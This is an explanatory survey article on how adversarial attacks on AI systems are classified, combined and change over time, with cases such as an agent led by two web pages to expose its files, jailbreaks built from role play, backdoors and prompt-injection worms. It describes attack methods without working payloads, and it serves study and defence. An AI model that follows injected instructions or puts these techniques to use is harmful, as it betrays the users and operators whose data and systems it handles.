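# Taxonomies of adversarial attacks that combine and evolve over time

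## What is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and what is it for?

An attack taxonomy is a set of named categories for attacks, with rules for assigning attacks to them. Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems cover the ways someone can deliberately make a system misbehave, for instance by getting it to misread a road sign, reveal training data or follow a stranger's instructions.

The practice comes from computer security. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that organisations could not combine or compare what they knew about security incidents because each used its own terms. They proposed a small shared vocabulary, arranged as a taxonomy. Research on attacks against machine learning now has a similar problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev,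 Oprea and colleagues (2025) note notable differences in terminology between communities and count more than 11,000 papers on the subject since 2021 on a single preprint server.

### The basic attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, small changes to the image of a stop sign have led vision systems to classify it as a speed limit sign.

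Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters directly. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that retrains regularly on incoming mail. The attacker first sends harmless messages containing words from a planned advertisement. The filter learns to associate those words with ordinary mail and later lets the advertisement through. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker trains the model to make an error when an input contains a hidden pattern, then adds that pattern to an input to trigger the error.

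Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model itself. In membership inference, the attacker queries a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

Language models brought further types of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a user whose request was refused might present it again as a scene in a novel and get an answer. Prompt injection is attacker text that a model follows in place of its operator's or user's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system. For example, a customer might enter text that a shop's chatbot treats as a new instruction, causing it to disclose the shop's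 confidential settings. Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads. An assistant asked to summarise an inbox may read an email containing an instruction to forward the other messages, and follow it. The user has done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack.

Jailbreaks defeat a model's safety training and prompt injections defeat somebody's instructions, but a single input can do both, and usage of the two terms is not settled. The attack index of Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for jailbreaks. Its only entry under misuse, meaning the use of a model for purposes its developer tries to block, is prompt injection.

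### Sorting attacks by their properties

The names above mix several properties: when the attack happens, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker gets in. An alternative is to sort attacks by each property separately. A property used this way is called an axis.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes for classifying attacks on learning systems. Its running example was a program that monitors network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion.

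- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the system, or analyses it offline, to discover information.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as any intrusion that gets past the detector.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets hostile inputs accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

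Each axis has two values, so together they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. The 2006 table has only seven descriptions for the eight combinations. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues supplied a spam-filter example for every one:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
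| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train the filter to block ordinary mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

Other researchers adopted the vocabulary. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, uses the causative/exploratory split to classify poisoning. The axes still reflect their origin, though, and suit a filter that sorts inputs into good and bad. A jailbreak fits fairly well as an exploratory integrity attack, because a harmful request passes for an acceptable one. Membership inference fits badly, because the attacker learns something private without getting hostile input accepted or stopping the system from working.

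Vassilev and colleagues cover more ground. They classify attacks on five bases:

- The type of system, which is either predictive (it sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does) or generative (it produces text, images and so on).
- The stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, broadly training or deployment.
- The attacker's goal. For predictive systems this is to break availability, integrity or privacy, and for generative systems misuse joins the list.
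- The attacker's capabilities. For predictive systems there are six: control of training data, of the model, of test data or of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which records that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples.
- The attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box covers the range between.

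The scheme for predictive systems is meant to apply to all kinds of data, such as images, text and audio, so it does not classify attacks by data type. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the ordinary software around a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They describe the most widely studied and currently effective attacks and do not claim to be exhaustive. NIST intends to update the document.

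### Trees and axes

Taxonomies come in two basic shapes, and the email that tells an assistant to forward a mailbox shows the difference.

In a tree of exclusive categories, an analyst answers one question at each fork and arrives at one leaf. The email might go under generative systems, then privacy, then indirect prompt injection. Bishop and Bailey (1996) had this structure in mind in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* when they defined a taxonomy as a classification system that allows one to identify something uniquely. Their model was biology, where each species has its own path through the branches.

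In a scheme with several axes, the analyst answers each question independently and records a row of values. For the same email, the values are generative system, deployment stage, privacy, control over content that the model reads, and no knowledge of the model's internals. Bishop (1995), in *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities*, already classified security flaws along several axes.

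Suppose instead that the attacker wants the assistant to give a false summary and has no interest in the mailbox. The tree then puts this email on the integrity branch, away from the first email, although both get in by the same route and much the same precautions would stop them. If the tree split first by route of entry, the two emails would sit side by side, but attacks on privacy would be scattered over the whole tree. The order of the forks therefore determines which similarities a reader can see. On the axes, by contrast, only the value for the attacker's goal changes.

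Axes also need fewer terms than a tree. Howard and Longstaff describe an attack as a path through five columns, in which the attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target to reach an unauthorised result. The columns hold 8, 3, 11, 7 and 5 terms. These 34 terms give 9,240 possible paths, and a tree that kept all the distinctions would need a leaf for each. Many of the leaves would be empty because, as Howard and Longstaff point out, some pairings of action and target are unlikely or impossible. With axes, however, an attack no longer has one short name, and an analyst who knows only two of the five values has an incomplete record.

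In practice, taxonomies mix these shapes. The index of Vassilev and colleagues looks like a tree, with the attacker's goals as its main branches, but it lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Prompt injection has the same identifying number each time, while model poisoning has three different numbers under three headings. One of those headings is "supply chain attacks", which describes a means of access rather than a goal. Some of this may be a mistake. Since June 2025, NIST's page for the publication has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page, which contains the model-poisoning entries for predictive systems.

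### What makes a taxonomy good

Computer security has a standard list of criteria. Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a 1994 book by Amoroso, ask that categories be:

- mutually exclusive: an attack that fits one category fits no other;
- exhaustive: every possible attack has a category;
- unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where an attack goes;
- repeatable: different people classifying the same attack get the same answer;
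- accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them;
- useful: sorting attacks this way yields some insight into the field.

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) give a longer list of ten properties, following Hansman's work on attack taxonomies. The added properties include having a clearly defined classification procedure, reusing existing terminology, and being comprehensible to people outside the field.

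These criteria are hard to satisfy together. Sorting attacks by result alone, into corruption, leakage and denial of service, comes fairly close to making the categories mutually exclusive, but Howard and Longstaff object that so few categories provide little insight. A long list of techniques is more informative, but its entries overlap. For example, such lists usually include both computer viruses and logic bombs (code that does its damage when some condition is met), yet a virus may contain a logic bomb. A category called "other" can be added to cover whatever a list leaves out, but Howard and Longstaff take it as a sign that the list may not be exhaustive.

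Even with clear axes, classifications can also be hard to repeat. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous spectrum, so two careful analysts can draw the line between targeted and indiscriminate attacks in different places. Their definition of an availability attack also changed between their two papers. In 2006 it covered both letting hostile inputs in and keeping legitimate ones out, but by 2010 it usually meant keeping legitimate ones out.

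Exclusivity is the hardest criterion to meet, because real attackers generally use several methods. Howard and Longstaff therefore separated three levels: a single event, an attack made up of steps, and an incident. They also expected any taxonomy to fall short on some criteria, since it only approximates reality. Other taxonomies do not try to be exclusive. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, for teams that respond to security incidents, explicitly warns that an incident can fall under more than one class.

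### Four uses

How much a failed criterion matters depends on what people want the taxonomy for, and there are four main uses.

One use of a taxonomy is reporting incidents. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, meant their scheme for incident reports, statistics and warning bulletins, among other things. They sorted intrusions by technique and result, and took the viewpoint of the system's owner because earlier schemes suited only developers and vendors. Coarse categories can be enough here. CESNET, which operates the Czech research network, says in *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII* that trend graphs of common attacks do not need a very detailed division, and that teams exchanging incidents usually attach fuller information anyway. Trusted Introducer advises teams to keep to the main categories when they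 exchange data, since finer ones cause confusion between organisations. Repeatability matters for this use because combined statistics mean little if two teams label the same attack differently.

Taxonomies are also used to model threats, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities, so threat modelling relies mostly on the axes for goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a company whose assistant reads incoming email has to consider indirect prompt injection, but it can rule out poisoning through users' data if its model never learns from that data.

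Taxonomies also help measure test coverage, the share of the categories, or of their combinations, that a test set contains. Barreno and colleagues describe security evaluation as a continual process of identifying classes of attack, testing the system against them and strengthening it. Coverage can differ greatly depending on whether it counts categories or combinations. Suppose a test set has only two attacks on a spam filter, one causative, targeted and against integrity, and the other exploratory, indiscriminate and against availability. Together they include all six categories on the three axes, so coverage by category is 100%, but they represent only two of the eight possible combinations, so coverage by combination is 25%. Neither figure reflects attacks missing from the taxonomy.

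The last use is matching defences to attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues accompanied their table of attacks with a table of defences in the same layout. Against causative attacks they suggested regularisation, which penalises complicated rules and so reduces the influence of individual training examples. Against most of the targeted attacks they added randomisation, because a partly random boundary between "normal" and "intrusion" is harder to push past one particular point. For exploratory attacks they suggested hiding information about the system. They called this part of the paper speculative, and Vassilev and colleagues, who also pair classes of attack with mitigations, caution that many mitigations rest on experience rather than proof and may fail against new techniques. For this purpose, a category is good if the same defence works against every attack in it. Randomisation raises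 the system's ordinary error rate, and regularisation makes it slower to adapt to new data, so a defender who misjudges the class of an attack may incur these side effects and still be exposed.

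## How do attacks combine?

A composite attack uses two or more basic techniques, or primitives. Jailbreaks are often composite. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) counted the techniques in a collection of jailbreak conversations. Role play, in which the user asks the model to act as a character, appeared 331 times as part of a composite attack, while no technique appeared on its own more than 51 times. The techniques in a composite attack can also serve different purposes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, separates the technique that carries the harmful request from additions that only make the model more likely to comply.

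Attackers can combine techniques in six ways:

- Layering: one input contains several techniques side by side. For example, a user sets a request inside a novel and also claims to be a doctor.
- Transformation: the attacker applies one technique to the result of another, such as rewriting a request as a story and then translating the story.
- Splitting: the attacker spreads the parts over several inputs, and the parts come together later.
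- Chaining: the steps happen in order, and each makes the next possible.
- Combining life-cycle stages: the attacker tampers with the model during training and with its input after deployment.
- Hybrids: the attacker joins an attack on the model to a conventional attack on the software around it.

An attack can be both split and chained, because splitting describes where the attacker puts the parts and chaining describes the sequence of steps.

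Order matters most for transformations, because each one acts on the output of the previous one. For example, a grey pixel might have a value of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One transformation brightens it by adding 0.2, and another raises the contrast by multiplying its value by 1.5. Brightening first gives (0.4 + 0.2) × 1.5 = 0.9, but raising the contrast first gives 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. Similarly, an attacker can translate a text request and then encode it, but not the other way round, because encoding leaves no words to translate.

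### Attacks split across inputs

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented attack on Devin, a coding agent that reads web pages while it works. The attacker prepared two pages. The first led Devin to serve its files from a local web server and then open the second page, which led it to expose that server to the internet and disclose its address. Neither page contained the whole attack, since the first made the files available only locally and the second relied on the server already running.

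The Devin attack is also a chain, since the first step made the second possible. Kill-chain models focus on this aspect by describing attacks as a series of stages. But a chain need not be split across several inputs. One page could have given Devin the entire sequence of instructions. Chang and colleagues would then classify the attack as single-payload, however many actions the agent took, because they count the inputs the attacker supplies.

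A filter that checks each page separately may find nothing clearly malicious in either, so a defender may have to link information from different sources and keep it over successive interactions to catch the attack. Chang and colleagues examine StepJack, a benchmark that tests this kind of attack on agents that operate graphical interfaces.

In the Devin case, the agent itself combined the parts. In a Mosaic Prompt, another kind of split attack, a malicious user asks for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and assembles the answers outside the system. Even a complete record of one conversation would therefore not reveal the finished result.

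Attacks can also be split across skills, the add-ons that extend an agent. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) tested pairs of skills that were benign individually. Some pairs produced malicious behaviour when an agent used them together, and attacks succeeded across eight types of behaviour. Many pairs failed even though they supplied all the necessary capabilities, because success also depended on how the skills connected. Refining one skill in a failed pair made attacks more effective, and refining both helped most. The pattern held for both models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

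### Union and composition

A system shown to withstand attacks A and B separately may still fail when someone uses A and then B.

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y the correct answer. Let S1 be the set of changes the first attack can make to an input, and S2 the set the second can make.

- The classifier is robust to the union of S1 and S2 if f(a(x)) = y for every change a in S1 and f(b(x)) = y for every change b in S2.
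- It is robust to their composition, in that order, if f(b(a(x))) = y for every a in S1 and every b in S2.

Robustness to the union does not imply robustness to the composition. The reverse holds if each set includes leaving the input unchanged, because an attacker can then skip either step.

Suppose a classifier has a margin of 1.0, meaning that its answer changes only if an attack lowers its score by more than 1.0. One attack can lower the score by at most 0.6 and another by at most 0.7, so each fails alone. But if their effects add up, the two together can lower it by 1.3 and change the answer. A tester who tries each attack separately on every input and records the worse result would still report perfect robustness.

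The effects of two combined attacks may not be additive. If both exploit the same weakness, the second may do little further damage. Whether a composition is stronger than the union therefore depends on the attacks, as *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed for image classifiers.

Their attacker had less freedom than full composition allows, because it could mix two attacks but had to divide one budget between them, for instance by using half the permitted strength of each. In the example above, half of each attack removes 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, less than the 0.7 that the second attack removes alone. If damage is proportional to budget, no such mix can do more damage than the stronger attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, when both attacks add noise to the pixels.

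Rotation can behave differently. Suppose the second attack rotates the image, removing 0.7 at full budget and 0.5 at half. Combining it with noise at half budget, which removes 0.3, removes 0.8 in total, more than either attack removes at full budget. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing noise with small rotations and shifts is stronger than either alone for certain linear classifiers in a simple statistical model.

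They then tested neural networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples. For each training image, they ran both attacks and trained on the more damaging result. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test images:

| Images | Attacks | Accuracy against the worse attack | Accuracy against a mix |
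|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR10 | Noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR10 | Two types of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

As the theory predicted, mixing noise with rotation made a large difference, while mixing two types of noise made little. An attacker with the full budget for both attacks would have at least as many options, so full composition could lower accuracy further.

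Defending against the union of two attacks lowered accuracy, even though the attacker applied only one to each image. On MNIST, a model trained only against noise reached 91.4% accuracy against noise, and one trained only against rotation reached 94.6% against rotation. A single model trained against both reached 83.8% when the attacker chose the more damaging attack for each image.

### Longer sequences of image attacks

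*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) automated the search for effective sequences of attacks. Each attack in a sequence started from the image that the previous one produced. The pool of 32 operations included one that did nothing, so a sequence could also represent a single attack. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the best candidates, searched for sequences that caused many errors with little computation.

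The number of candidate sequences grows quickly with their length. For one type of noise, the search could choose from six attacks or doing nothing, with eight settings for strength and eight for number of steps. A sequence of just three such choices therefore has (7 × 8 × 8)³ possibilities, or about 90 million.

Mao and colleagues compared sequences, which compose attacks by applying each one to the previous one's output, with ensembles, which take the union of several attacks by running them separately and keeping whichever result fools the model. In their introductory example, a spatial change followed by a simple noise attack caused a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two.

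Two leading defences from a contest to distinguish birds from bicycles scored nearly 100% against individual attacks, but their accuracy fell to around zero when Mao and colleagues applied the same attacks in sequence. They concluded that the defences had overfitted to single attacks. However, stacking strong distortions can eventually make an image hard for people to recognise too, and a classifier's error is then weaker evidence about its security.

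On standard tests with limited noise, sequences helped much less. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) reported an improvement of up to 1% over AutoAttack, an ensemble of four fixed attacks. The rules of the tests probably explain much of this difference. In the noise tests, Mao and colleagues trimmed the total change back to an overall limit between attacks, so a longer sequence searched the same set of permitted images more thoroughly. The bird-and-bicycle test had no overall limit, so a sequence could reach images that no single attack could produce.

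Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied the order in which attacks are applied. They used six changes to an image, which can be applied in 720 orders: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and pixel noise. To find a damaging order, their method assigns each change a probability for each position, adjusts the probabilities to increase the classifier's error, and then derives an order from them. It also optimises the strength of each change.

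On CIFAR-10, a model trained to resist noise classified 10.8% of images correctly when the six changes came in random order, but only 3.7% when the method chose the order. Across ten runs, the chosen order reduced accuracy significantly more than random order did for every model.

Hsiung and colleagues also measured what happened as they stacked more changes on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy for a model with ordinary training, a model trained against noise (Fast-AT), and a model trained against composite attacks by their own method:

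| Changes | Ordinary training | Noise training | Composite training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 27.8% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| The above and rotation | 33.4% | 12.7% | 44.5% |
| The above and brightness | 25.8% | 7.0% | 42.2% |
| The above and contrast | 21.1% | 3.6% | 38.9% |
| The above and pixel noise | 0.0% | 1.0% | 11.8% |

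Training against noise did not protect against the other changes. The noise-trained model started with lower accuracy and lost a larger share of it, about 93% after five changes, compared with 72% for the ordinary model. Composite training helped considerably but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 16 percentage points. The abstract's claim of robustness to any combination of the tested attacks is still too strong, since accuracy against all six was only 11.8%.

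Single-attack tests also poorly predicted which models would do best against composite attacks. Hsiung and colleagues took ten leading models from a public robustness ranking and compared their order under AutoAttack and under composite attacks. The rank correlations were only 0.36 and 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten models is a small sample, but a buyer who relied on the published ranking could easily miss the model that does best against composite attacks.

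### Synergy and interference

To tell whether combining two techniques helps, a tester needs a baseline. Suppose one jailbreak technique succeeds on 10% of requests and another on 20%. If an attacker tries each separately and their successes are independent, both fail on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of requests, so at least one works on the remaining 28%.

A composite attack that succeeds on 60% of requests shows synergy, because it does much better than trying the parts separately. One that succeeds on only 5% shows interference, because either part would work better alone.

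The 28% figure assumes that the two techniques succeed independently. Separate attempts would succeed on only 20% of requests if the second technique worked wherever the first did, and on 30% if the two never worked on the same request. Overlap may be common. Tramèr and Boneh found that, for most images, their models trained on several attacks resisted either all of them or none. A tester can avoid assuming independence by running both techniques on the same requests and counting those where at least one works.

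*Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), which studies pairs of automatic prompt transformations, uses a weaker criterion. It counts a pair as synergistic if it succeeds more often than either transformation alone. In the example above, a composite with a 25% success rate would count as synergistic, although trying the two transformations separately would have a 28% success rate. The weaker criterion makes sense if an attacker gets only one attempt, but an attacker who can make several would do better with the separate attempts than with this composite.

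*Compositional Jailbreaking* also requires both transformations to survive in the final prompt, which rules out pairs in which the second erases the first. For example, turning a text into rhyme and then translating it word for word will probably lose the rhyme. The result then tests only translation, even if it is labeled as a combination.

How often people combine attacks is weaker evidence that the attacks strengthen each other. In the conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* examined, attacks based on impersonation or fiction were the largest family listed, but they succeeded in only 105 of 696 cases (15.1%). Automatic attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 (23.5%). Attackers may favour this kind of role play because it is easy to write. Showing that it strengthens other techniques would require running the same attacks with and without it.

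Some more direct evidence comes from earlier work cited in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), in which stacking several separators, which mark a break between the attacker's text and what comes before it, worked better than using one. Such gains may depend on how much the attacks differ. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, pairing two noise attacks with the same principle and objective yielded little improvement, whereas adding an attack with a different objective helped. This fits the toy case, in which two attacks gain most when they reduce different parts of the margin.

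### Poisoning combined with evasion

Some attacks, such as backdoors, need access at two stages of a system's life. Taxonomies usually classify backdoors as poisoning, but they have no effect until the system receives an input with the hidden pattern.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied how tampering with a model interacts with modifying its input. Their attacker could supply a tampered model, for instance by offering it ready-trained for others to download, and later supply a modified input. Larger changes to the input were easier to notice, and larger changes to the model caused more errors on other people's inputs.

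The method alternates between changing the input and retraining the model. First, it holds the model fixed and changes the input to bring the model's output closer to the desired wrong answer. Then it holds the input fixed and retrains the model on a mixture of ordinary data and copies of that input. It repeats these steps until neither brings much improvement, which typically takes fewer than 20 rounds.

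Pang and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. The clearest result came from images of skin lesions, which the model sorts into seven diseases. They limited both the change to the input and the side effects of poisoning to about a fifth of their levels when each attack is used alone. The model's average confidence in the wrong diagnosis was about 0.25 with only a modified input, about 0.4 with only a poisoned model, and above 0.8 with the joint attack.

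These figures are confidences rather than success rates, so the 28% calculation does not apply to them. They are still striking, because the separate figures add up to only 0.65. Pang and colleagues call the effect mutual reinforcement. But the joint attacker had two budgets, while each of the others had one. The fairest way to isolate the benefit of planning the stages together is to compare the joint attack with a poisoned model and a modified input that were prepared separately and then used together. Pang and colleagues say their method beats such a combination, but the figures they give for the skin images are for each attack alone.

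Combining the stages also let the attacker accept a little more of one drawback in exchange for much less of the other. On traffic signs, using 5% of the input change that a stand-alone evasion attack would need cut the side effects of poisoning by almost half. An attacker who knows that a defender checks only one stage can also shift more of the attack to the other. On ImageNet pictures, as the attacker relied more on changing the input and less on tampering with the model, one method's detection rate for suspicious inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while detection of the tampered model fell from 63% to 44%.

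Retraining the model on adversarial inputs, a standard defence against evasion, did not stop the joint attack. Against the skin-image model retrained this way, an ordinary evasion attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. The joint attack succeeded close to 80% of the time, with a maximum input change 30 times smaller.

### Hybrids with conventional software attacks

Language models now write web pages, query databases and operate other programs, so an attacker can use a model to reach flaws in ordinary software. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, describe three such hybrids:

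- Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a user's browser. In a documented case involving the DeepSeek chatbot, a prompt led the model to produce such code. The chat page ran it, which exposed the user's login credentials.
- Cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker causes a logged-in user's software to send a request that the user never intended. An agent with access to several services can carry out a whole series of these requests. An attack on ChatGPT's plugins used one plugin to trigger actions in another.
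- SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run an unauthorised query. With a language model in between, the attacker can ask in ordinary language, and the model writes a valid query that returns other people's records.

The DeepSeek attack chained a weakness at each step: the model followed the instruction, the web page displayed the model's output without checking for code, and the browser ran the code. McHugh and colleagues argue that conventional defences fail here because they check what users type but not what the model produces. Conversely, a filter for malicious prompts may miss an encoded web exploit. Defenders can also break the chain at more than one step. If the page had treated the model's output as untrusted text, the prompt would have produced only a strange-looking reply.

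McHugh and colleagues classify prompt injections on three axes. The delivery vector is how the attack arrives, either directly or indirectly. The attack modality is the type of payload, which can be multimodal (hidden in images, audio or video), code injection, or hybrid. Propagation behaviour is how the attack persists or spreads. A recursive injection makes the system generate further prompts that compromise it, while an autonomous one copies itself from one AI agent to another. In one demonstration, an autonomous AI worm called Morris-II spread through email assistants without any action by their users.

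The axes describe some combinations well. An email worm, for example, is indirect in delivery and autonomous in propagation. The value "hybrid" is less informative, because it shows that an attack joins two fields but not which techniques it joins. It also overlaps with code injection. McHugh and colleagues classify malicious database queries written by a model as hybrids, but cite a vulnerability involving model-written SQL as an example of code injection.

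There is also less evidence on hybrids than on image classifiers. McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, a company that holds a patent on defences against prompt injection, and they acknowledge that few studies measure how often hybrid attacks succeed in practice. Their cases show that such attacks are possible but do not include the separate success rates needed to measure synergy. For many hybrids, comparing those rates would make little sense, because if the prompt is the only way to get hostile code onto the page, the software attack always fails without it.

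## How do attacks change over time?

Attacks on AI systems change in four ways:

- Mutation: the wording changes but the technique stays the same. For example, a user who used to present a request as a scene in a novel now presents it as a scene in a play.
- Drift: attackers keep using the same techniques, but in different proportions. Role play might fall from half of all jailbreaks to a fifth while translation becomes more common.
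- Adaptation: an attacker revises an attack in response to a particular defence, for instance by rewording a prompt until a filter lets it through.
- New techniques: a new feature of the system makes a new attack possible. Indirect prompt injection needs a model that reads outside content, such as web pages or the output of tools. An assistant with long-term memory lets an attacker plant an instruction in one conversation that takes effect in another.

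These changes often occur together. Attackers usually adapt by mutating an attack, and a new technique that works well then spreads, which is drift.

Only some changes call for new categories:

| Change | What to update in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Mutation | Add an example to the existing category |
| Drift | Update the counts, with dates |
| Adaptation | Add an example and note which defence it targets; add a category only if the revision uses a new technique |
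| New technique | Add a category, or a new value on an axis |

Drift can ruin a defence without changing the categories of attack. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined hostile code from 2011 to 2025 in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Over that period, the share of encoding, an old trick for hiding code, fell from 19.3% to 2.3%. In 2023 the detection rate of machine-learning tools dropped by 47.66 percentage points because the tools had learned to look for complicated code and attackers were now writing simpler, cleaner code.

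### Telling a new technique from a mutation

A defence that copes with mutations may fail against new techniques. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on altered versions of known attacks and on whole attack families left out of training. The best detector scored 99.8% on the altered attacks and 76.2% on the unseen families. A neural network scored 90.9% and 25.8% respectively. These detectors read traffic statistics rather than text, so the figures do not apply to language models, but the same two tests would be useful for them.

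For jailbreaks, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built an alarm that should respond to an unknown attack method but not to a switch between known ones. It reads the model's internal representation of each prompt and compares it with past prompts from each known method. For a method k, the value p_k is roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual for the method as the new one. The alarm then computes

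C = min over k of the average of −log p_k over the last ten prompts.

Because C is the minimum, it is high only if no known method explains the recent prompts. Suppose there are two known methods, A and B. If the prompts come from A, p might be about 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B. The averages are then 0.7 and 4.6, so C is 0.7. If the attackers switch to B, the two averages eventually swap and C soon returns to 0.7. If the prompts fit neither method and p is 0.01 for both, C rises to 4.6. The alarm goes off when C stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

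Qian and colleagues tested the alarm on eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The alarm detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Switches between known methods caused false alarms in only 0.6% and 0.3% of cases, respectively. However, each test stream contained only one method at a time. A mix of prompts from several known methods can look unfamiliar as a group, so traffic from many users at once could cause more false alarms.

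The unknown methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The correlation between a method's distance from its nearest known neighbour and its detection rate was 0.98. Some of these misses may matter little to a taxonomy, because a method that closely resembles a known one may belong in the same category. But a model can represent two prompts similarly even when they use different techniques, so an analyst would have to check whether the methods belong together.

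### JailbreaksOverTime

Most collections of jailbreaks are undated, so they cannot show how attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts covering February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. The other 3,000 came from 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used archived copies of the site to estimate each text's votes day by day, then drew ten jailbreaks for every day. Half the time, on average, they favoured texts with many votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. Otherwise they favoured texts that were gaining votes quickly, to imitate experienced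 users who follow trends. They then paired each jailbreak with a different harmful request. Most of the drift in the dataset is therefore simulated from votes rather than observed in what people sent to a model.

A detector trained on the first month's data went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the next nine months.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or benign. The researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct and trained a new detector. Only the first month had human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when each detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign prompts:

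| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |

Retraining a detector on its own labels works if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to recognise them. Each correct label then gives the next detector slightly more information about how attacks are changing. If a jailbreak is too unfamiliar, the current detector labels it benign, and retraining on that label trains the next version to do the same.

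The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human labels and allowed a 0.3% false alarm rate, weekly retraining on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks. Monthly retraining caught 95.6%, barely more than the 95.5% caught without retraining. Retraining on human labels instead caught 99.8% on both schedules.

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, to detect unfamiliar attacks. It recognises a jailbreak by its effect rather than its wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system separates the harmful request from the text around it, puts ten other harmful requests into the same text, and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the text works as a general-purpose jailbreak.

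Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. That is worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but the order reversed on two automated methods missing from the dataset. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a request, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers:

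| Attack | Caught by retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

Active monitoring acts only after a harmful answer exists, and it misses attacks that work for a single request. It also flags a text as a jailbreak without identifying the technique, so an analyst still has to classify it.

The dataset is also narrow, containing only single-turn, human-written, general-purpose jailbreaks from 2023. The researchers removed more than 1,000 single-purpose role-play prompts. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% happened without any adaptation to the detector.

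### Newer evidence from live systems

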